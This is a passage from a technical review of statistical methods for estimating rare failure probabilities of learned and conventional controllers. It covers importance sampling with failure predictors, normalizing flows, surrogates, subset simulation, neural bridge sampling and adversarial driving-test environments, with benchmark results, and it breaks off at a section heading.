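The cross-entropy method needs a graded score. If the simulator returns only "fell" or "did not fall", the worst tenth of a sample without failures can't be identified, so the first refit is impossible. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with their simulated humanoid. They think fitting a proposal to the finished agent's rare falls would have taken far more episodes than training the agent did.

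Instead they used failures from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often. The training logs already recorded each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained, and whether the episode ended in failure. The researchers trained a second model to predict failure from the first three, then set training progress and noise to the finished agent's values. The resulting failure predictor, r(x), estimates the probability of failure for each starting condition x.

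A predictor that learns from weaker agents will usually overstate how often the strong agent fails. This does little harm if the predictor ranks the starting conditions correctly, since multiplying r(x) by a constant leaves the proposal unchanged.

The tester controls only the starting condition. The rest of the randomness, in the agent and its surroundings, is out of reach, so the same x may fail in one episode and pass in the next. If h(x) is the true chance of failure from x, the variance of the estimate is

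(1/N) [∫ p0(x)² h(x)/q(x) dx − p²].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p0(x)√h(x). A starting condition that fails once in a hundred episodes should therefore get a tenth as many tests, relative to its likelihood, as one that always fails. Testing in proportion to h(x) would give it only a hundredth as many, and each of its failures would then have 100 times the weight of a failure from the condition that always fails. When every x either always fails or always passes, √h equals h and the best proposal is again q*. Otherwise, no q can reduce the variance to zero.

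To sample from this proposal with r in place of h, Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling, drawing x from P0 and keeping it with probability √r(x). The density p0 cancels, as it did for filtered draws from P0, and the weight is Z/√r(x), where Z is the average of √r(x) under P0. This cancellation mattered for the humanoid because its starting poses came from about 60 million recorded ones, with no formula for their likelihood. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than one half, with larger ones suited to a predictor that overestimates and smaller ones to one that underestimates.

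They tried the method on the humanoid and on a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The input for the car was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: episodes to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the risk | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
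| Driving: episodes to estimate the risk | 11,000 | 750 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the numbers of episodes needed to estimate the true risk to within a factor of 3 with 95% probability. This loose target requires plain Monte Carlo to run only enough episodes to expect four or five humanoid falls.

The saving is about 3,000-fold for finding a humanoid failure but only 34-fold for estimating how often failures occur. To search for failures, the researchers drew 10,000 starting poses and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, so the predictor only had to be accurate for a few very risky poses. An estimate must also include, in the right proportions, failures from moderately risky poses, which are far more numerous.

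The search speedup is smaller when measured in computing time, because the predictor takes time to train. On average, finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with plain Monte Carlo and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. Including training, the predictor was about 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

The method can also help a developer choose which version of a controller to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In plain Monte Carlo testing, 36 of them had no failures, so the researchers could not rank those 36. Using the failure predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from the 36. Taking the newest version would not have worked, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

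These figures exclude the episodes used to train the predictor, 200,000 for the humanoid and 150,000 for driving. Excluding them is fair for a developer, who already has the logs. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished controller would have to obtain weaker versions of it and run them to collect such episodes.

### When the finished controller fails in a new way

A strong agent may fail in ways its weaker versions never did. Training tends to remove the common failures, and the few that remain could be quite different. If the predictor rates the situations that cause them as safe, the sampler will hardly ever test those situations.

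Uesato and colleagues concede that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They say it worked well in the domains they studied, and they give several reasons for optimism. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, which keeps most situations in the sample. Their humanoid predictor also compares each pose with the most similar ones in the logs and raises the predicted risk when none is close. Finally, a tester can run plain Monte Carlo alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures, so the combined method never needs more than twice as much simulation as plain Monte Carlo.

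They also argue that if the sampler had badly neglected some failures, the huge weights of those failures would have made the estimates scatter widely, which did not happen.

That last argument is good evidence about the humanoid and the racing car, because the researchers repeated the estimates many times and knew the true risk from up to 20 million plain Monte Carlo episodes. It is much weaker for someone with one estimate and no benchmark, because failures missing from the sample cannot add to the calculated error. Running a plain Monte Carlo test in parallel is a safeguard only for failures common enough that the plain test would have found several on its own.

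In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a risk score on the successes and failures of robot controllers. They used the score to direct further training towards risky situations and also to direct the testing, so more depends on its accuracy. For a four-legged walking robot with a failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, they ran about 120,000 weighted episodes per configuration. The improved robot's estimated failure rate was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. They also tested a physical robot arm in 50 weighted trials, but the effective sample size was only 12.4, even counting the successful trials.

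In this system, the finished controller also uses the risk score to determine when a specialist trained on hard cases takes over from the ordinary controller. If the score is too low for some hazard, the ordinary controller handles that hazard, and the test rarely includes it. Mixing in some uniformly drawn situations keeps the estimate unbiased, but a small test may still contain no examples of the hazard. He and colleagues note that their confidence intervals for the physical robot do not include uncertainty in the score. Training a separate score for the evaluation would make it less likely that the controller and the test miss the same hazard.

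### More flexible proposals

O'Kelly's proposals could only shift and rescale simple distributions, which works poorly when the failure set has several separate parts. For the controller that fails both below −5 and above 5, the best single normal proposal is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 5.2. It needs about 2,700 draws to reach a 10% relative error, and most of them fall on the safe inputs between −5 and 5.

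Normalizing flows can take more complicated shapes. A flow is a neural network that turns a draw u from a simple distribution, usually the standard normal, into an input x = T(u) through a series of invertible steps. Because T is invertible, the density of x follows exactly from the density of u:

q(x) = φ(u) / |det J_T(u)|,

where φ is the density of u, and the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J_T measures how much T stretches space around u. A flow can therefore serve as a proposal.

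*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) uses a normalizing flow as the proposal. It passes several normal distributions through one shared flow and adds a penalty that pushes the components apart, so they do not all settle on the same failures. The method needs no known failures to start. It uses a graded score to approach the failure set gradually and draws part of each batch from a broad distribution to keep exploring.

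One of their test problems has two standard normal inputs and fails when the absolute value of their product is at least 10. This gives four separate failure regions, one in each quadrant, with a total probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 runs per round, the typical error was 2% with four components and 49% with two. The larger error is about what we would expect if each of the two components found one region and the other two regions were missed. Using ten times as many runs per round reduced the two-component error only to 38%. On a problem with 40 correlated inputs and a failure probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, the typical error was 12%. The stated settings, 700 rounds of 100 runs and 2,000 final draws, total 72,000 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 15 million for the same error. All of these test problems are mathematical formulas, and none involves a learned controller.

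Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, instead fit the flow to the outcomes of many ordinary simulation runs, such as the final position and speed of a racing car. They then search for failures among the values of u, known as the latent space. There the outcomes form one round cloud, however stretched or lopsided they were originally, so a simple proposal can explore them more evenly. For each type of failure, they find the smallest ellipsoid around a set of points that represents it, and count any draw inside as a failure without running the simulator again.

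They compared applying the cross-entropy method in the latent space with applying it directly to the outcomes. The errors below are relative to plain Monte Carlo and are shown with their spread over repeated trials. Coverage is the fraction of real failures with a generated sample nearby.

| System | Failure probability | Error, latent space | Error, direct | Coverage, latent space | Coverage, direct |
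|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | +48% ± 8% | −54% ± 27% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Cornering racing car | 0.62% | −4% ± 1% | −1% ± 66% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | −61.5% ± 0.1% | −100% ± 0% | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The latent space clearly improves coverage, and the direct method misses the F-16's failures altogether. But the latent-space estimate for the F-16 is less than half the true value, and 20 repeated trials all gave the same estimate to within a fraction of a per cent. More draws cannot fix this error. It must come from the flow, which may give the wrong probability to the region where failures lie, or from the ellipsoids, which may not match the real failure set.

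A badly fitted flow therefore has different effects in the two methods. In Helal and Elvira's method, the flow supplies the density q in the denominator of the importance weight, and p0 is known separately, so a bad fit requires extra runs. In Kruse and colleagues' method, the flow stands in for the input model, which is the numerator, so any error in the flow directly affects the estimate.

These failures are also not really rare. Kruse and colleagues used a million simulated flights to train the flow for the F-16. At a failure rate of 0.43%, those flights would contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give the failure probability to within about 1.5% of its value. The flow could still be useful if the tester wanted to change the definition of failure many times without running new simulations, which is one of its intended uses.

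### Guiding the tests with a surrogate

When each run takes a lot of computation, even a few thousand learning runs may be too many. A surrogate is a statistical model that takes little computation and predicts the safety score for inputs not yet simulated. Renganathan and Booth use a Gaussian process, which interpolates between the known scores and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They use the prediction and its uncertainty to compute π(x), the probability, given the runs so far, that input x fails.

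They then build a proposal roughly proportional to p0(x)π(x) and mix in some draws from P0, so that every part of the input space can still be sampled. The share of draws from P0 falls slowly as the surrogate improves. Each batch of five runs updates the surrogate and the proposal, and also counts towards the estimate.

Counting every run avoids the waste in the driving experiment, where 500,000 learning runs contributed nothing to the final figure. Renganathan and Booth do it by replacing q in the importance weight with the average of all the proposals used so far, weighted by the number of runs from each. The estimator is

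p̂ = [weighted share of failures according to the surrogate] + [weighted average of actual minus predicted failures].

Evaluating the surrogate takes almost no compute, so the first bracket can use a very large number of draws. The second bracket uses only the real runs and corrects the surrogate's errors.

For a loaded steel shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate was accurate after fewer than 100 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a 10% relative error. For a loaded beam with four inputs and a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 75 runs were enough.

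Results this good depend on the surrogate being right almost everywhere that affects the estimate. With fewer than 100 real runs, the correction can remove only the surrogate errors that those runs happen to hit, and the precision comes mainly from the surrogate. Relying on the surrogate is reasonable for a steel shaft, whose stress and twist follow smooth formulas. A learned controller could be much harder to interpolate, because a small change in what it observes may switch it from braking to swerving.

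Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that strongly non-smooth functions may slow the method down, and that Gaussian processes and their density estimates scale poorly with the number of inputs. They tested the method on problems with at most five inputs. A tester could still use a surrogate on a controller if a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of one car cutting in, described most of the danger. The motorway simulation has 428 inputs, far more than the method can handle in its present form.

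## Reaching rare failures in stages

The cross-entropy method approaches rare failures by lowering the threshold round by round, but in each round it has to fit a proposal distribution from a fixed family, such as the normal distributions. When the failure set has an awkward shape, the family may not contain a good fit. Other staged methods avoid this problem by carrying a population of simulated inputs from one threshold to the next. At each threshold, the tester only has to estimate how often a run that has reached it also reaches the next one, which is closer to failure.

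Take six decreasing thresholds, γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γ₆ = γ, and let F_k be the set of inputs with f(x) ≤ γ_k. Each set lies inside the one before it, and the last is the failure set, so

p = P0(F₁) · P0(F₂ | F₁) · … · P0(F₆ | F₅).

If p is the product of six factors of 0.1, it is 10⁻⁶. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) compares this to tossing a coin. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but it is the product of twenty factors of one half, and a few hundred tosses are enough to estimate the probability of heads on a single toss.

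With N independent draws, the squared relative error of one factor of 0.1 is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. When the errors are small and independent, their squares add up, so the product of six factors has a squared relative error of 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 draws per level and 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² with the same relative error would take twelve levels and twice as many draws at each, or four times as many draws in all, while plain Monte Carlo would need a million times its earlier 100 million.

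These figures assume that the tester can draw independent inputs from P0 conditional on each level. That is hard at the last level, because only one draw in 100,000 from P0 lands in F₅.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation gets around this by starting from inputs that have already reached the level. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting, and work on learned controllers often uses the name adaptive multilevel splitting. The usual version goes as follows:

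1. Draw N inputs from P0 and simulate them.
2. Sort the runs by safety score and set the threshold γ₁ so that the worst tenth fall below it.
3. Keep the inputs of the worst tenth and discard the rest.
4. Start a Markov chain from each kept input. Propose a small random change, accept or reject it by the Metropolis rule for p0, and simulate the result. If its score is above γ₁, return to the previous input. Nine such moves from each kept input bring the population back to N.
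5. Set the next threshold below which the worst tenth of the new population fall, and repeat from step 3.
6. Stop once at least a tenth of the population fails outright. After L thresholds, the estimate is 0.1^L times the share of failures in the last population.

The kept inputs are already draws from P0 conditional on F₁, and the moves preserve that distribution, so the chains need no warm-up. In the example with one normal input and failure above 5, the levels would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Just under 29% of the inputs above 4.75 are also above 5. Even with independent draws, a 10% relative error would take about 40,000 runs here, compared with about 4,570 for the cross-entropy method. A normal proposal suits this problem very well, so a method that doesn't assume a shape has no advantage.

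Keeping a tenth is a compromise between the number of levels and the number of runs each one needs, like the choice of ρ in the cross-entropy method. Au and Beck found that 0.1 worked well, and later analyses confirmed that it is close to the best choice.

The size of the proposed changes matters more. If they are too large, most of them leave the level and the chain keeps repeating the same input, while changes that are too small are accepted but hardly move the chain. Zuev's rule of thumb is to make the changes about as large as the normal spread of each input, or to adjust their size until the simulator check accepts 30% to 50% of them.

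The ordinary Metropolis rule works poorly in high dimensions. If a tester changes 1,000 standard normal inputs at once by about one standard deviation each, the likelihood typically falls by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, and the rule almost never accepts the change. Au and Beck's version applies the rule to each input separately, then simulates the combined result. This requires independent inputs. If the inputs are dependent, the chain can usually change the independent random numbers that the simulator uses to generate them.

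Zuev tests the method on a system with 1,000 standard normal inputs that fails when their sum exceeds 200, which has a probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each estimate used 3,000 samples per level, or about 30,000 runs in all, and the average of 100 estimates was 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would almost certainly have returned zero.

The individual estimates varied a lot, with a relative error of 74%. Independent draws at every level would have given about 17%, so correlation within the chains raised the number of runs needed for a given accuracy nearly twentyfold. The method still needed far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo, which would need about 14 billion for the same relative error.

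### The score and the density

Like the cross-entropy method, subset simulation needs a graded safety score. The tester must also be able to evaluate p0 up to a constant factor for the Metropolis moves, but doesn't need a proposal distribution with a known density. Corso and colleagues add that subset simulation scales better to many inputs than methods that fit a parametric proposal.

If the simulator can resume a run from the middle, the tester can do without p0 as well. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this form of splitting to a driving controller. At each level, the method discards the runs that stayed above the threshold and replaces them with copies of the others. It then resimulates each copy from an intermediate moment by which the score has already fallen below the threshold, so every copy belongs to the level. The simulator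 draws the new randomness from the correct distribution, so the tester doesn't have to compute its likelihood.

A diffusion model generates its output by starting from noise and removing it in many small random steps. It can draw inputs, but the density of the finished input is generally impossible to compute. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using the densities of the individual steps. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution with known mean and variance. Their method shifts the mean towards the rare event and multiplies the weight of the draw by the ratio of the original normal density to the shifted one. Whenever the weights become too unequal, it copies draws with high weights and drops those with low weights.

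The estimate is provably unbiased however badly the shift is chosen, though a bad shift increases the variance. In a test on a climate emulator, the method estimated the probability of combined heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, it was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

Heat and drought can be measured directly from the generated weather. To score a learned controller, the tester would have to run it on each generated input, and the shift would need the gradient of that score. The speed-ups may therefore not apply to learned controllers.

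### Neural bridge sampling

A hard threshold only tells the chain whether a proposed input is inside the level. It gives no indication of which change would bring the run closer to failure. Sinha and colleagues replace the thresholds with a gradual penalty in a method they call neural bridge sampling. Its intermediate distributions P_k have the unnormalised densities

ρ_k(x) = p0(x) · exp(−β_k · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

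A failing input keeps its full density, and a passing one loses more the further its score is above γ. With β = 2 and a score measured in seconds, a run that scores one second above γ keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of its density. At β = 0 the distribution is P0, and as β grows it approaches P0 conditional on failure. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Helal and Elvira smooth the edge of the failure set in a similar way, with an S-shaped function that they make steeper each round.

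Because the penalty changes smoothly, the sampler can use the gradient of f. Moving every input in the direction that lowers f would find failures but distort their frequencies, and correcting the distortion requires second derivatives of the score. In a test problem with two inputs, this squeezes the draws onto two lines.

Sinha and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that treats the input as a ball rolling over a landscape that is lower where ρ_k is higher. Each step gives the ball a random push and lets it roll for a short time, then a Metropolis test accepts or rejects its new position. The gradient of log p0 pulls the ball towards likely inputs, and the gradient of f pulls it towards failure, more strongly as β grows. The motion preserves volume, so the method needs no second derivatives.

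Each round begins by choosing the next β so that the penalty reduces the total density to about 30% of its previous value. The sampler then resamples the 1,000 current inputs according to their new weights and moves each of them eight times. If Z_k is the integral of ρ_k, the failure probability is

p = (Z₁/Z₀) · (Z₂/Z₁) · … · (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) · (share of the last population that fails).

The ratios take the place of the factors of 0.1 in subset simulation. To estimate one, the bridge estimator uses draws from both neighbouring distributions:

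Z_k/Z_{k−1} = E_{P_{k−1}}[√(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1})] / E_{P_k}[√(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k)].

The numerator is ∫√(ρ_{k−1}ρ_k) dx divided by Z_{k−1}, and the denominator is the same integral divided by Z_k. The integral cancels, which leaves Z_k/Z_{k−1}.

The accuracy of each estimated ratio depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Let G be the integral of the square root of the product of their normalised densities, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. With N well-mixed draws from each distribution, the squared relative error of one ratio is about (2/N)(1/G² − 1), which is 0.47/N for G = 0.9 and 6/N for G = 0.5.

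More rounds would increase the overlap but would also take more simulation. The "neural" part of the method increases the overlap without adding rounds. After each round, the sampler trains a normalizing flow to map the current population to a standard normal distribution. An invertible map leaves Z_k unchanged, so the estimator can compare the mapped distributions, which nearly coincide. Training the flow uses existing runs, but evaluating the mapped densities adds 2,000 runs per round to the 8,000 for the moves.

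The flow also makes moves easier, because the sampler can make them in the mapped space, where the population is roughly spherical. The Metropolis test still uses the true density, so a poorly trained flow makes sampling less efficient but doesn't change the target distribution.

Sinha and colleagues show that the gain in efficiency over plain Monte Carlo is of order 1/(p log²p). The number of rounds grows with log(1/p), and the logarithm is squared because more rounds increase both the number of runs and the error of the product. For p = 10⁻⁵ the expression is about 750, but it leaves out a constant factor that can be large. It also assumes a large population and chains that mix well, meaning they move freely through each distribution. The idealised calculation for subset simulation gives a gain of the same order, so gradients and flows can help only by improving the constant and the mixing.

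### Results on six problems

Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six problems, repeating each estimate ten times. On each problem, every method had the same number of simulator runs, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table gives the relative mean-square error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)². A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%, and a method that always answered zero would have a value of exactly 1. The column "plain, expected" gives 1/(Np), the value plain Monte Carlo would average over very many repetitions.

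| Problem | Failure probability | Plain, measured | Plain, expected | Splitting | Bridge without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 2.50 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
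| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling has the smallest error in every row. The measured and expected values for plain Monte Carlo differ by at least a factor of two in four rows, so an average over ten repetitions is only a rough estimate.

Based on the expected values, plain simulation would need about 490 times as many runs to match neural bridge sampling on the two-input problem, 47 times as many on Rocket 1, and between 2 and 9 times as many on the other four. A run that also returns the gradient of the score is counted here as one run, although computing the gradient takes extra work.

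On a large cluster, the time needed also depends on how many runs must happen one after another. The splitting method in this comparison discards only the safest tenth of the population at each level, so it needs about 105 levels for MountainCar. With ten moves per level, that makes over 1,000 runs in sequence. Neural bridge sampling needs about 100 sequential steps, each with 1,000 runs in parallel.

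### A verified controller with a small push

MountainCar is a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The controller receives 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for the power it uses. Ivanov and colleagues trained a small neural network for the task, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They proved that it would score above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4, provided the car started at rest. For the proof, they computed a region that contains every state the car could reach.

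Sinha and colleagues kept the same starting positions but gave the car a small random initial velocity, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. In 50 million plain runs, the controller scored 90 or less about 800 times, a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The proof is still correct, but it covers only starts with zero velocity. If the starting velocity is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of such a start is zero. The estimate likewise depends on which velocities the input model allows.

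With only two inputs, this problem should have been easy for splitting, but splitting had a relative mean-square error of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo was probably lucky in those ten repetitions, since its expected error is 0.62. The safer conclusion is that splitting was no real improvement, rather than that its error was more than twice as large.

Even so, splitting's error was some forty times larger than it would have been with independent draws at every level, which would have given about 0.013. On the two-input test problem, the same calculation gives 0.014 and the measured error was 0.016, so the method was nearly as accurate there as it would have been with independent draws.

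Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of MountainCar's failure region, which is extremely irregular and sharply curved. A step long enough to move the chain far along such a region usually lands outside it and the sampler rejects it, while a short step stays inside but barely moves the chain. The population at each level then consists largely of near-copies of a few ancestors, so the estimate depends on which ancestors happened to survive.

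Gradients alone reduced the error only slightly, to 0.39. Adding the flows reduced it to 0.095, which still corresponds to a typical error of 31%.

### Rockets and racing cars

The two rockets have to land upright on a pad in gusty wind, and landing more than 15 metres from its centre counts as a failure. The input contains 100 numbers, five for each second of a 20-second descent. Both rockets use a conventional feedback law, so this example tests the estimator on a system without a learned controller. Rocket 1 can correct its course with up to 15% of the main engine's thrust and Rocket 2 with up to 10%. Stronger thrusters make landing safer but leave less room for payload.

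The stronger thrusters reduce the failure rate about tenfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Rocket 2 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for Rocket 1. Both rates are above the design target of 10⁻⁵. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs could show this for Rocket 2 but not for Rocket 1, where it would produce only two failures on average. Neural bridge sampling showed it for both, so an engineer would know that even Rocket 1 needs a larger pad or a better design.

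The last two rows of the table come from CarRacing, a simulated driving task in which the controller receives only images as input. Both agents are neural networks that other researchers had trained. AttentionAgentRacer selects the most important patches of each image, while WorldModelRacer compresses the image and predicts what will come next. The two performed almost equally well on average in two million plain runs each, with mean rewards of 903 and 899 and standard deviations of 49 and 46.

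A catastrophic failure here means a reward of 150 or less. AttentionAgentRacer fails this badly in about 25 of every million runs and WorldModelRacer in about 9.5, so WorldModelRacer fails less than half as often despite its slightly lower average reward. Two million runs of each agent contain only about 50 and 19 such failures, respectively, but that is enough to make the ranking fairly secure. Plain Monte Carlo with about 100,000 runs could not distinguish the agents at rewards below 160.

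The inputs are the angles and distances of the 12 checkpoints that define the track. Both agents have trouble where neighbouring checkpoints differ sharply, but they fail in different ways. When failure is defined more loosely, as a reward of 225 or less, AttentionAgentRacer's failures form two separate groups and WorldModelRacer's form one.

These were the hardest problems for neural bridge sampling. A run takes up to a minute, and the rendering engine doesn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues computed them from a Gaussian process surrogate fitted to recent runs. The typical error of a single estimate was 48% for one agent and 35% for the other. With one estimate per agent, the difference in risk would be less than two standard errors. It becomes clear only when the ten repetitions are combined.

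The errors reported for CarRacing also include only the scatter between repetitions. The reference values were too uncertain to measure bias, so a consistent underestimate would not appear in the table.

### Subset simulation at a carmaker

At least one large carmaker already uses methods of this kind. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research papers on testing self-driving systems to 21 practitioners at the company. Most of the papers propose ways to generate dangerous scenarios, but in one, Ji and colleagues estimate a failure probability. They learn a distribution of car-following situations from recorded traffic, then apply subset simulation with an adaptive Markov chain. The practitioners said they already used subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo in similar forms, and that the main limitation was the high dimension of the scenario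 space.

That complaint deserves some weight, although it comes from one company and Song and colleagues report no measurements. But the number of inputs cannot fully explain the difficulty. The method worked on Zuev's example with 1,000 inputs because only their sum mattered and the failure region had a flat edge, while splitting gained almost nothing on MountainCar with just two. Realistic traffic may well combine many inputs with an irregular failure region.

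When discussing the 16 papers on scenario generation, the practitioners also questioned how realistic the scenarios were and said complex, multi-stage methods were hard to fit into their existing tools. They wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. A Markov chain needs a simulator that can run any slightly changed version of a scenario, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives that its testers cannot freely modify.

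## The likelihood of a whole simulated trajectory

In most of the examples so far, the simulator draws the whole input before the run starts. In real traffic, another driver may brake or change lanes at any moment, with a probability that depends on what the tested car has just done. To reproduce this, the simulator must make new random choices at every time step. The input x is then the starting positions and the full sequence of those choices.

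### One factor per step

Let s_k be the state at step k, meaning the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and let u_k be the random choices that the other drivers make there. The likelihood of the trajectory is

p0(x) = P(s₀) · P(u₀ | s₀) · P(u₁ | s₁) · … · P(u_T | s_T).

This assumes that the drivers' choices depend on the past only through the current state. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that drivers choose independently of each other within a time step, so each time step's factor is a product of one factor per vehicle.

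If the tester draws the starting state from P0 and the later choices from a proposal q, the importance weight is a product too:

w(x) = [P(u₀ | s₀)/q(u₀ | s₀)] · … · [P(u_T | s_T)/q(u_T | s_T)].

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* shows that the probabilities of the physics and of the controller's own actions cancel in the importance weight, because they are the same in the numerator and the denominator. The tester can therefore treat the controller as a black box, even if its actions are random.

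Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in with probability 1/1,000 at each step, and the tester raises this to 1/10. Each cut-in then multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1/100, while each step without one multiplies it by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Over fifty steps without a cut-in, the weight grows by a factor of about 185. A crash caused by a single cut-in after fifty such steps therefore has a weight of about 1.8, so it counts for more than it would in plain Monte Carlo, where every trajectory has a weight of 1.

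### How the scatter grows

The scatter of the weights depends on their second moment, the average squared weight under q, which is 1 when q equals P0. For independent steps, the second moments multiply. If each altered step has a second moment of 1.05, the product is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, for ten steps and 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, for 200 steps. The ordinary effective sample size of 17,000 runs would then be about one.

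For a normally distributed disturbance, an alteration with a second moment of 1.05 is small, shifting the mean by 0.22 standard deviations. How 200 such alterations affect the number of runs needed depends on what causes the failure. If the controller fails when the total of all 200 disturbances is too large, the alterations together shift the mean of that total by 3.1 of its standard deviations. With the failure threshold at that shifted mean, about 350 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 110,000 for plain Monte Carlo. But if only ten of the steps affect the outcome, the alterations to the other 190 only add scatter, multiplying the number of runs needed by 1.05¹⁹⁰, or about 10,600.

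The second case is usual in traffic, since most of what happens on a motorway doesn't affect any particular crash. Feng and colleagues make the same point more generally. Over a trajectory, the relative entropy between q* and q is a sum with one term per vehicle and time step, so the variance grows exponentially with the number of terms. Plain Monte Carlo avoids this because it has no weights to multiply.

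### Altering one vehicle at critical moments

Feng and colleagues use importance sampling for the few choices that could cause a crash and plain Monte Carlo for everything else. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

Its naturalistic part is an input model built from driving recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Restricted to motorways in dry daylight, the recordings supplied more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. At each one-second step, every simulated driver picks one of 33 manoeuvres (31 levels of acceleration, or a lane change to either side) with the frequency found in the data. The adversarial part works as follows:

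1. For every nearby vehicle and every manoeuvre it could make, estimate the probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested car. Since the controller is a black box, a simple driver model, the surrogate, takes its place in this calculation.
2. Multiply that probability by the manoeuvre's natural frequency. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
3. Add up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres. If the highest total is above zero, the moment is critical and that vehicle becomes the adversary.
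4. Draw the adversary's manoeuvre from its natural distribution with probability ε, and in proportion to criticality otherwise.
5. Multiply the weight of the run by P/q for that manoeuvre. All other vehicles behave naturally and leave the weight unchanged.

If the adversary's only dangerous manoeuvre is a cut-in, which has a natural probability of 1/1,000, and ε is one half, the adversary cuts in about half the time. The weight factor is then about 1/500 for a cut-in and about 2 for any other manoeuvre.

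Step 4 applies the same defensive mixture to one manoeuvre at a time. It keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, so the estimator is unbiased. With ε at one half, no single factor can exceed 2, but the factors from ten critical moments could still multiply to 1,024. The method therefore depends on there being few critical moments. In the experiments, it altered about six manoeuvres per mile, under 2% of those made near the tested car. Each test covered 400 metres, so it contained between one and two altered manoeuvres on average.

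Feng and colleagues tested one car that follows standard driving rules and one with a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. They ran each test until the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30% of the estimate.

| Tested car | Crash probability per test | Tests, plain Monte Carlo | Tests, with adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
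| Learned | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |

The learned controller crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, about 285,000 times as often as in natural traffic. The speed-up is far smaller than that because the weights are very unequal. The more than 1,000 crashes in the 23,200 tests gave the same precision as about 23 crashes in plain simulation.

The speed-up is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the learned controller's evaluation ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of tests was between 2,270 and 9,400, which implies speed-ups of 15,000 to 62,000. Some of this spread may come from the stopping rule. The calculated interval seems to be too narrow until a crash with a large weight occurs, so an evaluation can stop too early.

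### When the surrogate drives differently

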